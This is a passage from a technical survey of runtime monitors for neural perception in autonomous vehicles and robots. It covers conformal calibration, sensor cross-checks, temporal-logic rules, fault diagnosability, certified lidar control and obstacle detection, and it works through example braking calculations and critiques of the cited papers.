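*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes another remedy, calibrating only on dangerous cases. Suppose engineers have 99 independent perception errors from the braking car, and the monitor gives each a suspicion score. They set the threshold at the lowest of these scores and reject every image that scores at least as high. If the next error is exchangeable with the other 99, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lowest of all 100. The monitor therefore misses at most 1% of errors on average.

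The guarantee weakens with fewer examples. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the lowest miss rate that a method of this kind can enforce with $N$ examples is $1/(N+1)$. Luo and colleagues prove that, for any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores, trying to enforce a lower rate causes many false alarms. For instance, enforcing a 1% miss rate with nine examples would mean rejecting at least 90% of the good cases.

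### The cost of evidence

The 1% miss rate from 99 errors is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineers might have collected, and the set they did collect may have given them a worse monitor. The chance that their monitor's true miss rate exceeds 1% can be as high as $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 3% can be roughly 5%. A safety case is about one particular monitor, so it needs a stronger guarantee than this average.

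Suppose the engineers fix the monitor and then test it on $n$ new, independent errors. If its true miss rate were 1% or more, the probability that it would catch all of them would be at most $0.99^n$. They can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence once this probability is no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So they need 299 errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If it misses one, they need 473. Luo and colleagues use a more general inequality that would require about 15,000 errors for the same claim, because it is very loose for a monitor that misses nothing.

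Finding 299 errors is easy when the network errs often. The lidar detector that Yatbaz and colleagues studied missed something in 15% of frames. If a network makes one error per 100,000 frames, the engineers will need about 30 million labelled frames, or about 830 hours of driving at ten frames a second. They cannot label only the suspicious frames, because the errors that matter most don't look suspicious.

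The frames are not independent either. If the network overlooks a parked trailer for two seconds, it gets 20 frames wrong, but together they provide little more evidence than a single error. If errors typically come in runs of 20 and the overall error rate stays the same, collecting 299 separate runs takes about 600 million frames, or nearly two years of continuous driving.

A monitor doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed to show a given level of safety. If a network makes one error per 100,000 frames and its monitor misses 1% of them, one frame in 10 million contains an undetected error. Engineers could instead test the network and monitor as a pair, but showing with 95% confidence that the pair lets through fewer than one error in 10 million frames would take about 30 million independent frames with no undetected errors. That is as many error-free frames as the network alone would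 need. The monitor makes the result attainable, since the network alone would make about 300 errors in that many frames.

Engineers can collect errors faster by producing them on purpose, such as by driving at night, using a simulator or corrupting images, and might get 299 in a few days. But the miss rate they measure applies only to that mix of errors. In the runway experiment, the model-scope monitor caught about 20% of errors on ordinary images, 34% under the strongest brightness and 6% under the strongest noise. Engineers who apply a miss rate from staged errors to the road must assume that errors there are no harder to catch than staged ones.

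### Ground truth at design time

All these methods still need ground truth, but at design time instead of run time. This helps because engineers can measure distances with equipment too slow or expensive for a production car, or calculate them afterwards from a complete recording. Engineers also don't have to list every scene that might produce an image, as the theorem about lookalike scenes required, because the recordings show how often each kind of scene occurs.

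With a trained monitor, the guarantee is only statistical. If most tail lights that produce a certain image are 25 m away, the monitor may accept a reading of 25 m every time, including the rare occasion when the vehicle is at 17 m. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the monitor misses errors on the road no more often than it did on the recordings. This assumption is easier to state than the claim that the network reads familiar images correctly, and engineers can test it wherever they know the true distances. It is a weaker assumption about perception only to the extent that the monitor catches errors, and the monitors above raised many false alarms in doing so.

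Engineers also have to renew the evidence when the network or camera changes. If a software update changes the network, they can reuse the old recordings but need a new list of errors. A new camera requires new images as well as a new list.

Road conditions can change even if the car doesn't. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot in much the same way, and notes that wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour mean the guarantees "do not strictly hold for deployment data". Luo and colleagues argue that their method needs so few dangerous examples, often about 50, that engineers can collect a new set after a change, though they would first have to notice the change.

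Statistical tests for such changes check whether new cases still rank among the old ones as exchangeable cases should. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that these tests can miss a huge shift. In its example, two related quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, shift by 20 and 10, and the test does not detect the change. The shift is harmless for the predictions, because the relation between the two quantities stays the same and the coverage guarantee still holds.

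But this kind of test compares each prediction with the true value, so a car would need the true distances while driving, or at least afterward. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes methods that track a deployed model's error rate using only a few true labels, and one that uses none. The method without labels uses a second model to estimate the first one's errors, so engineers would have to establish how accurate the second model is under the new conditions.

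## Monitors that compare perception with other sensors, physics and time

Engineers can also build a monitor without recorded errors by having it check relations that should hold whenever perception is right. If a camera and a radar measure the distance to the same obstacle, the two readings should nearly match. A stationary obstacle ahead should get closer at the car's speed, and a lorry in the lane ahead should still be there a tenth of a second later. Cheng and colleagues call these approaches redundancy, domain knowledge and temporal consistency, and note that they also suit perception software without neural networks.

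### What a passed check shows

A violation of such a relation shows that something is wrong, but perception can also be wrong when the relation holds. Suppose the braking car's network always reports a distance that is 3 m too long. Its readings still fall by the correct 1.5 m every tenth of a second, so no check on speed or continuity can detect the error, and the car hits the obstacle.

A distance reading that is always 20% too long is easier to catch. The measured distance falls by 1.8 m every 0.1 s, which implies a closing speed of 18 m/s, while a radar that measures closing speed directly would show 15 m/s. Without this check, the car would start braking 17.3 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 4.2 m/s.

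In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) define several kinds of test by what their results reveal. An ideal test fails exactly when at least one of the faults it covers is present. The kind they consider easiest to build always passes when there is no fault but may pass or fail when there is one, so only its failures are informative. For example, if two detectors miss the same obstacle, their outputs match and a test that compares them can pass.

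They tested their monitors in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the mismatch triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car drew closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar missed it too, so the alarm stopped for a few metres, although the deer was still in the way. A car that took the end of the alarm to mean the road was clear could have resumed driving towards the deer.

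### When agreement proves the error bound

Agreement between two sensors can prove that a reading is accurate if one of them has its own error bound. This requirement was the objection in the regress argument, but a radar may meet it. If the radar is always within 0.5 m of the truth, and the monitor accepts only camera readings within 1.5 m of the radar's, then every accepted reading is within 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 m of the truth.

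This establishes the 2 m error bound for accepted readings, however poor the network is, without requiring any claim about images. But the tolerance has to come from the controller's proof. The position test in the Apollo experiments failed only when two sensors disagreed by at least 2.5 m, so even with a perfect radar it would have passed a reading that was 2.4 m too long.

The remaining assumptions are that the radar's 0.5 m bound holds on the road, that both sensors are measuring the same object, and that the object reflects enough signal for the radar to detect it.

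*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) reports that radar works well in bad weather and darkness, but that its signal can bounce off several surfaces on the way back, and the reflection from a single vehicle can change a lot with small changes in angle or distance. Even so, engineers can test the radar's bound by varying these conditions one at a time.

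It is harder to guarantee that both sensors are measuring the same object. Antonante and colleagues pair obstacles from two sensors by choosing those closest together, which favours agreement. Suppose a cyclist is 17 m ahead and a lorry is 41 m ahead in the same direction. If the network detects only the cyclist but places it at 40 m, and the radar detects only the lorry, the monitor compares 40 m with 41 m and accepts a reading that is 23 m too long.

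The bound also does not cover an obstacle that reflects too little, such as a wooden crate. If the network also misses the crate, both sensors report an empty road and the monitor finds no disagreement.

If the radar is this accurate, the controller could use its distance directly and, with a margin of only 0.5 m, start braking at 19.25 m instead of 20.75 m. The car needs the camera mainly for things that radar measures poorly or not at all, such as whether the obstacle is a pedestrian or a vehicle. Agreement about distance proves nothing about the camera's other outputs, so the proof covers only distance, the output for which the car least needs a camera.

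The camera can also act as a second detector, with the controller always using the shorter of the two distances. The car would then brake for a crate that only the camera detects, but also for every phantom obstacle that either sensor reports. It stops in time as long as the two readings are never both more than 2 m too long at the same moment, but that is still an assumption.

### Checking an estimate against physics

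A physical model can sometimes replace a second sensor. Engert and colleagues check a neural network that estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from radar data. Their physical model calculates the reflections such a vehicle should produce, accounting for which sides the radar can reach, how strongly they reflect and how the turning wheels affect the signal. The monitor compares these with the measured reflections and corrects the heading if the two fit poorly. On 1,192 frames of real radar data, this improved heading accuracy by about 19%.

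This check assumes that the model describes radar reflections accurately, an assumption engineers can test with vehicles at known positions. But the monitor uses the same radar data as the network, so if a signal bouncing off a wall creates a ghost vehicle, the network's estimate may fit the reflections well even though nothing is there.

### Rules about successive frames

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for checking how detected objects change from one camera frame to the next. Its rules are written in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "previously" and "until". Standard temporal logics work with a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects in view keeps changing. PerceMon's language therefore lets a rule refer to every object in a frame, along with its category, the detector's confidence in it and its bounding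 box (the rectangle drawn around it).

One example rule requires detections to be consistent:

$$P_t(o) > 0.8 \ \text{ and } o \text{ is away from the image edges} \;\Rightarrow\; P_{t-1}(o) > 0.7$$

Here $P_t(o)$ is the detector's confidence in object $o$ in frame $t$. The rule applies to every object in the current frame and also requires the object to have been present in the previous one. It exempts objects near the edges, where they normally enter and leave the picture. The rule also depends on a separate program, the tracker, to decide which detections belong to the same object.

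The rule is exact, and a monitor can evaluate it completely while the car is driving. But it can reveal a missed obstacle only after the network detects it. If the braking car's network overlooks an obstacle until it is 10 m away, the rule is violated only then, which is too late to avoid a collision at about 10.2 m/s. If the network never detects the obstacle, the rule is never violated. Correct perception can also violate the rule, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the picture.

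Another of their rules requires an object's bounding box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. The formula divides the overlap by the area of the current box, so a box that shrinks inside the previous one always passes. If a car judged distance by the size of the box, an obstacle could seem to jump from 20 m to 80 m away without breaking the rule, and the car could brake too late. Dividing by the larger of the two areas would catch this jump.

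Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the rules in a driving simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset. With ten objects in view, each rule took less than a thousandth of a second to evaluate. They did not measure the share of perception errors that the rules caught.

Relying on such rules means assuming that dangerous errors come and go quickly enough to break continuity, and early enough for the car to react. Engineers can test this assumption on recordings with known true states. It may not hold, because the lidar detector that Yatbaz and colleagues studied often missed a road user for several frames in a row.

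### Finding the faulty component

When two sensors disagree, the monitor may not be able to tell which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion. If the camera's output differs from the prediction much more than the radar's does, the camera is probably at fault.

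Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, calculate how many faulty components a set of comparisons can identify. They adapt a theory of fault-finding in computers with many processors, in which components test one another. A working component always gives a correct verdict, whereas a faulty one may give any verdict. A system of $n$ components is $t$-diagnosable if the verdicts are enough to identify every faulty component, provided there are no more than $t$ of them. This requires

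$$n \ge 2t + 1$$

If half the components are faulty and agree with each other, each half reports the other as faulty, and the verdicts don't show which half is right. To identify up to $t$ faulty components, at least $t$ others must also test each component, and a further condition rules out groups with too few links to the rest. With only a camera and a radar, $t$ is 0, so the pair cannot identify which sensor is faulty. Three sensors that all test one another can identify one faulty sensor.

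Having more modules does not always let a system identify more faults. Antonante and colleagues analyzed an 11-module system that works out a vehicle's position and found that it could reliably identify only one faulty module. In a smaller example, with three modules at three successive moments, adding comparisons over time raised the number to three. But this count treats a module at each moment as a separate component, so a single module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults. The higher number therefore mainly helps with brief faults.

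In the later Apollo study, 18 tests compared the outputs of the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the program that combines them. The tests looked for missing or extra obstacles, wrong positions and wrong categories. The number of simultaneous faults they were guaranteed to identify depended on how reliable the tests themselves were:

| Assumption about each test | Faults identified with certainty |
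|---|---|
| it fails whenever a fault it covers is present | up to 5 |
| it may pass, but only if all the faults it covers are present | up to 3 |
| it may pass whenever any fault it covers is present | 0 |

The guarantee therefore requires a claim about the tests, for instance that two detectors never make matching mistakes. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to ensure for networks trained on similar data. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds that the graph method relies heavily on a correct model of the system. For example, a model that treats two detectors as independent would be misleading if both depended on the same faulty clock.

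If a car only needs to brake, its monitor doesn't have to identify which component is wrong. In the Apollo experiments, reporting a fault whenever any test failed was right in 89% of cases. The method that was best overall at identifying faults scored 77% on this simpler task, because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm.

Identifying the faulty sensor matters if the car is to keep driving on the others. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) run several different perception networks in parallel and exclude any whose output deviates too far from the rest. They acknowledge that redundancy alone does not determine which output matches the actual surroundings. Excluding outliers works only if most of the networks are right.

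### Reports from other vehicles

Other vehicles and roadside sensors can provide a view that a car's own sensors lack. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining reports from these vehicles and sensors into a common model of the traffic situation and checking each car's perception against it. Pedestrians and cyclists carrying connected devices could also transmit their positions. If the common model contained a pedestrian whom a car had not detected, the car could hand control to a fallback system.

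A roadside camera viewing the scene from the side could easily distinguish tail lights at 17 m from tail lights at 25 m, which produce identical images when viewed from behind. It is therefore the kind of extra source that Alglave and Cousot's theorem requires.

But the common model also comes from perception systems. Castelino and colleagues describe these systems as "design time verified", which assumes some of the assurance the monitor is meant to provide. They also list delays, uncertain inputs and matching objects between reports as open problems. If a vehicle is moving at 15 m/s, a report 0.2 seconds old puts it 3 m from its current position, which exceeds the braking car's 2 m allowance. The monitor can correct for this by predicting the vehicle's motion, but the prediction may be wrong if the vehicle brakes.

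The proposal is a concept that its authors plan to test in simulation. Aslam and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring a useful extra layer when available, but not a replacement for onboard monitors. On an empty road, there may be no other vehicle to send a report.

### Rules defined by example images

All the rules so far use objects, distances or boxes that software has already extracted from the sensor data. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, published in May 2026, defines the terms of a rule by example instead. To define "the gripper is holding the block", an engineer supplies reference images of a gripper holding a block. A pretrained neural network, the encoder, turns every image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should have embeddings that are close together, so the condition counts as true at time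 $t$ if

$$\min_{g \in G} \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image, $G$ is the set of reference images and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. Engineers can then combine such conditions into rules, for example that a robot must not drop a block before reaching the box.

They set the threshold using recordings with known true states. One option balances misses against false alarms. Another uses conformal prediction to choose a threshold that has at least a 90% probability of detecting every moment when the condition is true in a new recording. This guarantee relies on the usual assumption of exchangeability.

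In a simulated driving task, the monitor with the balanced threshold detected 94% of the moments when the car was in a forbidden zone, but 31% of its detections were false. It agreed with the truth 96.5% of the time. But these figures imply that the car was in the zone only about 7% of the time, so a monitor that never detected anything would have agreed about 93% of the time. With the conformal threshold, which was meant to reduce misses, the monitor detected slightly fewer of the moments in the zone, at 92%.

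The method was also tested on robot arms, using the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. It averaged 0.817 on three simulated tasks, compared with 0.790 for the better of two rival methods, but scored only 0.593 on a block-sorting task. On five tasks recorded with real robots, it averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model from 2024 that answered questions about the images.

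The specification has largely moved into the embedding. Once the encoder, reference images and threshold are fixed, a rule is exact, but it only specifies what happens to embeddings. Using it to protect a robot means assuming that an embedding is close to those of the reference images exactly when the condition is true in the world. This assumption is about how a neural network interprets images, like the one the monitor was supposed to check. It is narrower, because it concerns one condition at a time, and engineers can test it on labelled recordings.

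A further test on real robots shows how the assumption can fail. The monitor had to detect whether the gripper had released an object. It detected every true case, but only 16% of its detections were correct, and the figures imply that it reported a release in almost every frame. An open gripper looks much the same before it grasps an object as after it lets go.

The monitor nevertheless scored 100% for recognizing that the robot had grasped an object and then released it. This score means little because every recording contained that sequence, and a monitor that reports a release in every frame will detect one after any grasp.

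Engineers could fix this rule by defining a release as an open gripper after an earlier grasp, which the logic can express. They could also have the monitor read the gripper's position sensor instead of images while the robot is working. This sensor provided the true labels in the test.

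## Monitors that check evidence supplied by the perception system

A gripper's position sensor shows whether the gripper is open without anyone having to interpret an image. A lidar reading can be just as direct. If the scanner receives a reflection from a wall 40 m away, the beam must have crossed 40 m of empty space. Jackson and colleagues base their design, certified control, on this kind of evidence. They adopted the design after concluding that a monitor with its own simple perception could not be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once.

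In certified control, the main system must send the monitor a certificate justifying each action. The certificate contains the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed, and a selection of sensor readings. It may also state what the readings should show. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to include but cannot alter or invent any. The monitor applies a fixed test to the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if the test fails. The trusted base still includes the sensors, the monitor, the low-level controller and the brakes, but no longer includes the neural networks.

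### Why checking can be easier than finding

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn gives the example of a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points match. An ordinary program only answers yes or no, so the user has to trust it. A certifying program also supplies evidence, which is a colouring if the answer is yes and a closed loop with an odd number of links if the answer is no, since nobody can colour such a loop with two alternating colours. The user can check this evidence without knowing how the program found it. Mehlhorn adds that verifying a program that checks this evidence is much simpler than verifying the program that solves the problem.

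When a car drives through snow, the hard part is deciding which lidar points are snowflakes. In certified control, the main system does this with a filter that removes points with few neighbours. The remaining points form a certificate, and the monitor only checks that they are far enough away and cover the road ahead. If the filter wrongly removes the points on a motorcycle, it leaves a motorcycle-sized hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate if the hole is larger than the permitted gap. The monitor also rejects the certificate if the filter leaves in a nearby snowflake, because that point is too close. Most mistakes by the filter therefore cause false alarms instead of missed errors.

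Not every answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. A matching between their points proves that they do, but proving that they don't seems to require ruling out every matching. They note that probabilistic checks can sometimes help in such cases.

### A certificate that the road is clear

The lidar certificate supports the claim that no obstacle stands within the car's stopping distance. Imagine a rectangular frame across the lane at exactly that distance. The certificate lists lidar points in horizontal rows, and the monitor calculates where the beam to each point crosses the frame. It then makes three checks:

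- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the frame.
- Spread: each row reaches from one side of the frame to the other, and the rows reach from top to bottom.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row are at most $g$ apart horizontally, neighbouring rows are at most $u$ apart vertically, and no point is more than $r$ above or below the stated height of its row.

Now suppose an obstacle stands in front of the frame. Seen from the scanner, it covers part of the frame. If that part contains an upright rectangle wider than $g$ and taller than $u + 2r$, the certificate cannot pass:

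1. Ignore a strip of height $r$ at the top and bottom of the rectangle. What remains is taller than $u$, so the stated height of at least one row falls within it. Every point in that row is then between the top and bottom of the full rectangle.
2. The points in that row cross the frame in steps of at most $g$. They cannot step over a rectangle wider than $g$, so at least one lands inside it.
3. The beam to that point would have had to pass through the obstacle, yet the reading puts the point at or beyond the frame. The obstacle therefore cannot be there.

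Jackson and colleagues give the height limit as $u + r$, which is slightly too small. If the rows are 20 cm apart and points may deviate by 5 cm, one row can deviate upwards and the next downwards, leaving a 30 cm gap. A 28 cm tall obstacle would fit through, although their formula rules out anything taller than 25 cm. The error is easy to fix, but it shows that even a short proof needs checking.

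For the braking car, the frame would stand 18.75 m ahead, or 20.25 m if certificates arrive every tenth of a second. If the lane is 3.66 m wide, the frame is 1.5 m tall and $g$ is 30 cm, 126 points would be enough, in nine rows 20 cm apart with 14 points each.

An earlier version of the paper by Jackson and colleagues describes using a horizontal gap that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 m, this rules out a car but not a motorcycle. The limit grows in proportion to distance, so at 18.75 m it would be about 18 cm.

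### The proof, the code and the model car

Jackson and colleagues proved the two parts of the safety argument separately. The first is that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They proved this by hand, writing down what must be true at each point in the program and showing that each statement leads to the next. The second is that passing the checks rules out large obstacles. For this they used Z3, an automatic solver, to confirm that a row of points cannot skip over a segment longer than the permitted gap. They say this check covers up to 100 points, but the loop in their code stops at 99. The solver did not check the step from one row to a whole frame, where the height limit is wrong.

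The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller's side has 2,162, a ratio of nearly 70 to one. That ratio depends heavily on how one counts libraries, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. The ratio would probably be much larger in a real car, since this controller used no machine learning. The monitor's small size matters more than the ratio because it made a proof by hand practical. Jackson and colleagues simplified the monitor from an earlier 82-line version by requiring the controller to sort the points, which also removed Python's sorting function from the trusted base.

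Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar scanner. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. With suitable filter settings, the controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road beyond was clear. They then altered the controller so that it also filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps that were too wide, so the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the mechanism works, but Jackson and colleagues give no rates of false alarms or missed errors.

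The lidar tests also left out the signatures. In separate timing tests, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds when the scanner and monitor shared a secret key, so speed should not be an obstacle. But a signature alone does not show that a reading is recent. The published lidar check does not check the time of a scan, so it would accept a genuine scan of an empty road taken a minute earlier. In a related experiment with camera images, Jackson and colleagues added timestamps, and the monitor stopped the car if it received no valid certificate for 0.8 seconds. The braking car would travel 12 m in that time.

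A more basic weakness is that the published code receives the stopping distance, the edges of the frame and the permitted gaps as part of the certificate. In a real car, these values would have to come from a trusted source. Otherwise a faulty controller could set the permitted gap to 10 m and get a certificate accepted even with a lorry in the lane.

### A certificate for the whole scene

Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extend the idea from an empty lane to a scene with several moving objects. The controller groups lidar points into objects, gives each object a velocity and labels the groups that belong to the ground. The monitor then applies five tests:

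| Test | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Spatial contiguity | The points in an object form a chain without large gaps |
| Consistent velocity | Those points all move at nearly the object's stated velocity |
| Sufficient density | Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains a point |
| Ground height | Points labelled as ground are at ground level |
| Collision distance | No point is closer than the car's stopping distance, given both velocities and assumed braking rates |

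The contiguity and velocity tests should catch a controller that merges two objects, such as a pedestrian and a car, into one. The density test should catch a controller that leaves an object out.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the method in four scenes in a driving simulator. The car followed another car, approached a stationary one, met a bicycle crossing the road, and came up behind two vehicles so close together that the controller could not tell them apart. The bicycle scene was based on the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In the simulation, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. But the controller had already identified the bicycle as an object, so we can learn little from this result about the perception failure that contributed to the real accident.

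The tests also have known weaknesses. They cannot detect when a controller splits one object into several. They may reject a surface that is almost edge-on to the scanner, because neighbouring points on it can be far apart. They do not yet allow for sensor noise or missing points.

Guajardo and colleagues want the monitor to rely only on readings that are present, never on missing ones. The density test makes this difficult because every cell needs a point, so the certificate represents the sky as points at infinite distance. A real scanner gets no reflection from the sky, but it may also get none from an object that absorbs its light. If the scanner signed a reading of "infinite distance" whenever nothing came back, a matt black obstacle could pass for sky.

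### What the braking car must now assume

With a lidar certificate, the braking car can stop in time even if its network reports an empty road. Its safety depends on physical assumptions. Each beam must travel in a straight line and reflect off the first solid object it hits. Any obstacle that matters must be larger than the gaps between beams, and the frame must be where the car is about to drive. Nothing may enter the cleared space before the car can stop, and the brakes must work.

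Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) state the assumption about beams for a different lidar monitor in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. They expect it to hold except when there is dust, smoke, fog or rain in the air, or when a surface is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. An absorbent obstacle returns no reading, which leaves a hole, so the monitor rejects the certificate. But a pane of glass may let the beam through to a wall behind it, and a mirror may deflect the beam to something farther away. Either can produce a genuine, signed reading that is too long, and the monitor may then accept the certificate.

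The assumption about beams is easier to state than "the network reads familiar images correctly", and easier to test because engineers can put glass, mirrors and wet metal in front of a scanner one at a time. It only has to hold when the network fails, since the car will hit a glass barrier only if the network overlooks the barrier and the beams pass through it.

The resulting guarantee is weaker. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap in the scan's points, so the monitor has to treat them alike and may brake for the bag. It can also miss thin objects, including poles, slanting branches and the arm of a parking barrier that lies between two rows of the scan. Jackson and colleagues accept these limitations, which in their view "weaken the safety property itself" but do not make the guarantee less credible.

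They add that if engineers had a sound method for recognizing a wider range of obstacles, they could presumably turn the argument for it into a certificate. If they could not, that would cast doubt on the method. Critics could reply that neural perception is such a method, since engineers use it to tell bags from rocks without being able to explain why it works.

So part of the specification problem remains. People want the car to stop for anything dangerous, and "larger than 30 cm in both directions" is only a substitute for that. But it is clear which objects this substitute leaves out, which is not true of a familiarity score. A regulator could look up how often small or thin objects cause serious crashes and decide whether the limit is acceptable.

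### Searching for obstacles instead

Not everyone accepts that a monitor with its own simple perception is unworkable. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* analyzes an existing lidar algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by geometry, without a neural network. Bansal and colleagues prove bounds on what it can detect. If an obstacle at distance $x$ has height $y$, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect it when

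$$y \ge ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. They tested it on 16 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. After inspecting them, Bansal and colleagues attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces. They concluded that it had missed nothing.

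This is good evidence that a simple detector can be sensitive, but all 16 scenes had clear weather, so the test does not cover snow. It also counted only missed obstacles, not false alarms. The labels came from successive frames, so the 7,565 cases are not independent.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a monitor around this detector that overrides the main system when the main system overlooks an obstacle. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a stationary obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The older design completed the route in only one of ten runs, because it usually stopped for the obstacle even though it was not in the way. When the monitor also received lane boundaries from the main system's neural network, the car completed seven of ten. With both designs, the car avoided every collision when the obstacle was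 in its own lane.

The improvement makes the monitor depend on learned perception again. Bansal and colleagues assume that the lane boundaries are correct, and argue that a car with the wrong boundaries would be unsafe anyway. They acknowledge that if lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new design can be riskier than the old one. For example, a wrong boundary could make the monitor treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move, although it holds for obstacles moving away from the car.

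### Later work on free space

The claim that a region is empty suits this approach well. *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim more precise by defining a map as correct if every place it marks as free really is free. The requirement is one-sided, like the braking car's error bound, so a correct map may still mark free space as unknown. As a robot moves, its estimate of its own position drifts, and obstacles it mapped earlier may no longer be where the map shows them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore shrink the free region at each step by the largest error they expect. In their tests, a rover using this method stopped before hitting obstacles it had mapped earlier, while rovers using standard methods hit them.

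Their proof assumes that the camera detects every obstacle in view. They exclude windows and glass doors, which infrared depth cameras often miss. *KEPT* (2026) deals with poor sensing in enclosed spaces, where airborne particles, lost readings or shallow viewing angles can make a wall appear farther away than it is. It uses recorded errors to decide how far the vehicle should stay from apparent walls. The resulting claim about free space is statistical and depends on how well the recordings represent later conditions.

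*Planning to Stop* (2026), by Zheng, Zhang and Liu, cites certified control and uses certificates to plan a robot's movements through tight spaces. A checker confirms that the robot's whole body will clear the obstacles and that the robot will stop within its goal. In a test with a tolerance of 5 cm, the planner produced certified movements for 61 of 139 tasks. An outside planner found routes for 119 of the tasks, but only 13 of those routes could be certified. A rejected route may still be safe, so demanding proof can rule out many usable movements. The certificate covers only the movement and explicitly assumes that the data on the surroundings includes all the space obstacles occupy, which is the claim the lidar certificate was designed to support.

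### Intent, lanes and signs

A perception system can certify that a space is free because a beam that crosses the space provides physical evidence that it is empty. No sensor reading provides similar evidence that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there. *SANDO* (2026), a trajectory planner for surroundings with moving obstacles, enlarges each obstacle to cover the farthest it could move, so it does not need to predict intent. It assumes a limit on the error in each obstacle's estimated position.

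This would make the braking car very cautious. The car takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and a person running at 3 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time, so the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. A more tolerant rule would have to assume that most pedestrians stay where they are, which lidar readings cannot establish.

Lane markings are an intermediate case. Jackson and colleagues designed a lane-marking certificate that contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and matched to bright marks or edges in the image. The check caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system, in recordings of real journeys. But it failed when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded.

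Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line too. Jackson and colleagues therefore added lidar points to show whether the line lies on the ground. In a test with the model car, the monitor correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. But the monitor could not check where the main system placed the ground, so the algorithm that finds the ground stayed in the trusted base.

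They consider the lane certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one because following lane lines is "a social convention". The meaning of painted lines depends on rules people have agreed on. At roadworks, for instance, old markings may still be visible beside temporary ones, and both sets could pass every geometric test.

Road signs raise the same problem. Lidar can show that a flat panel stands beside the road, and a camera image can show that it is red and octagonal. Neither shows whether the sign applies to this lane or is a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* leaves out road signs and object types because a car does not need them to avoid a collision. That is true of a car that only has to brake for whatever is in front of it, but a car that has to give way at a junction also needs to know what the sign means. For that it still relies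 on a network that nobody can check in this way.

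## Layered monitors that end in a simple backstop

When a monitor needs a neural network of its own, engineers can put a simpler monitor behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) defend this arrangement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They agree with critics that nobody can yet assure learned perception, meaning justify a claim that its failure rate stays within a stated limit. They also agree that a monitor of perception often needs machine learning. But they argue that the chain of monitors can end in a backstop, a last-resort mechanism simple enough for conventional engineering to assure.

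### The dependability perspective

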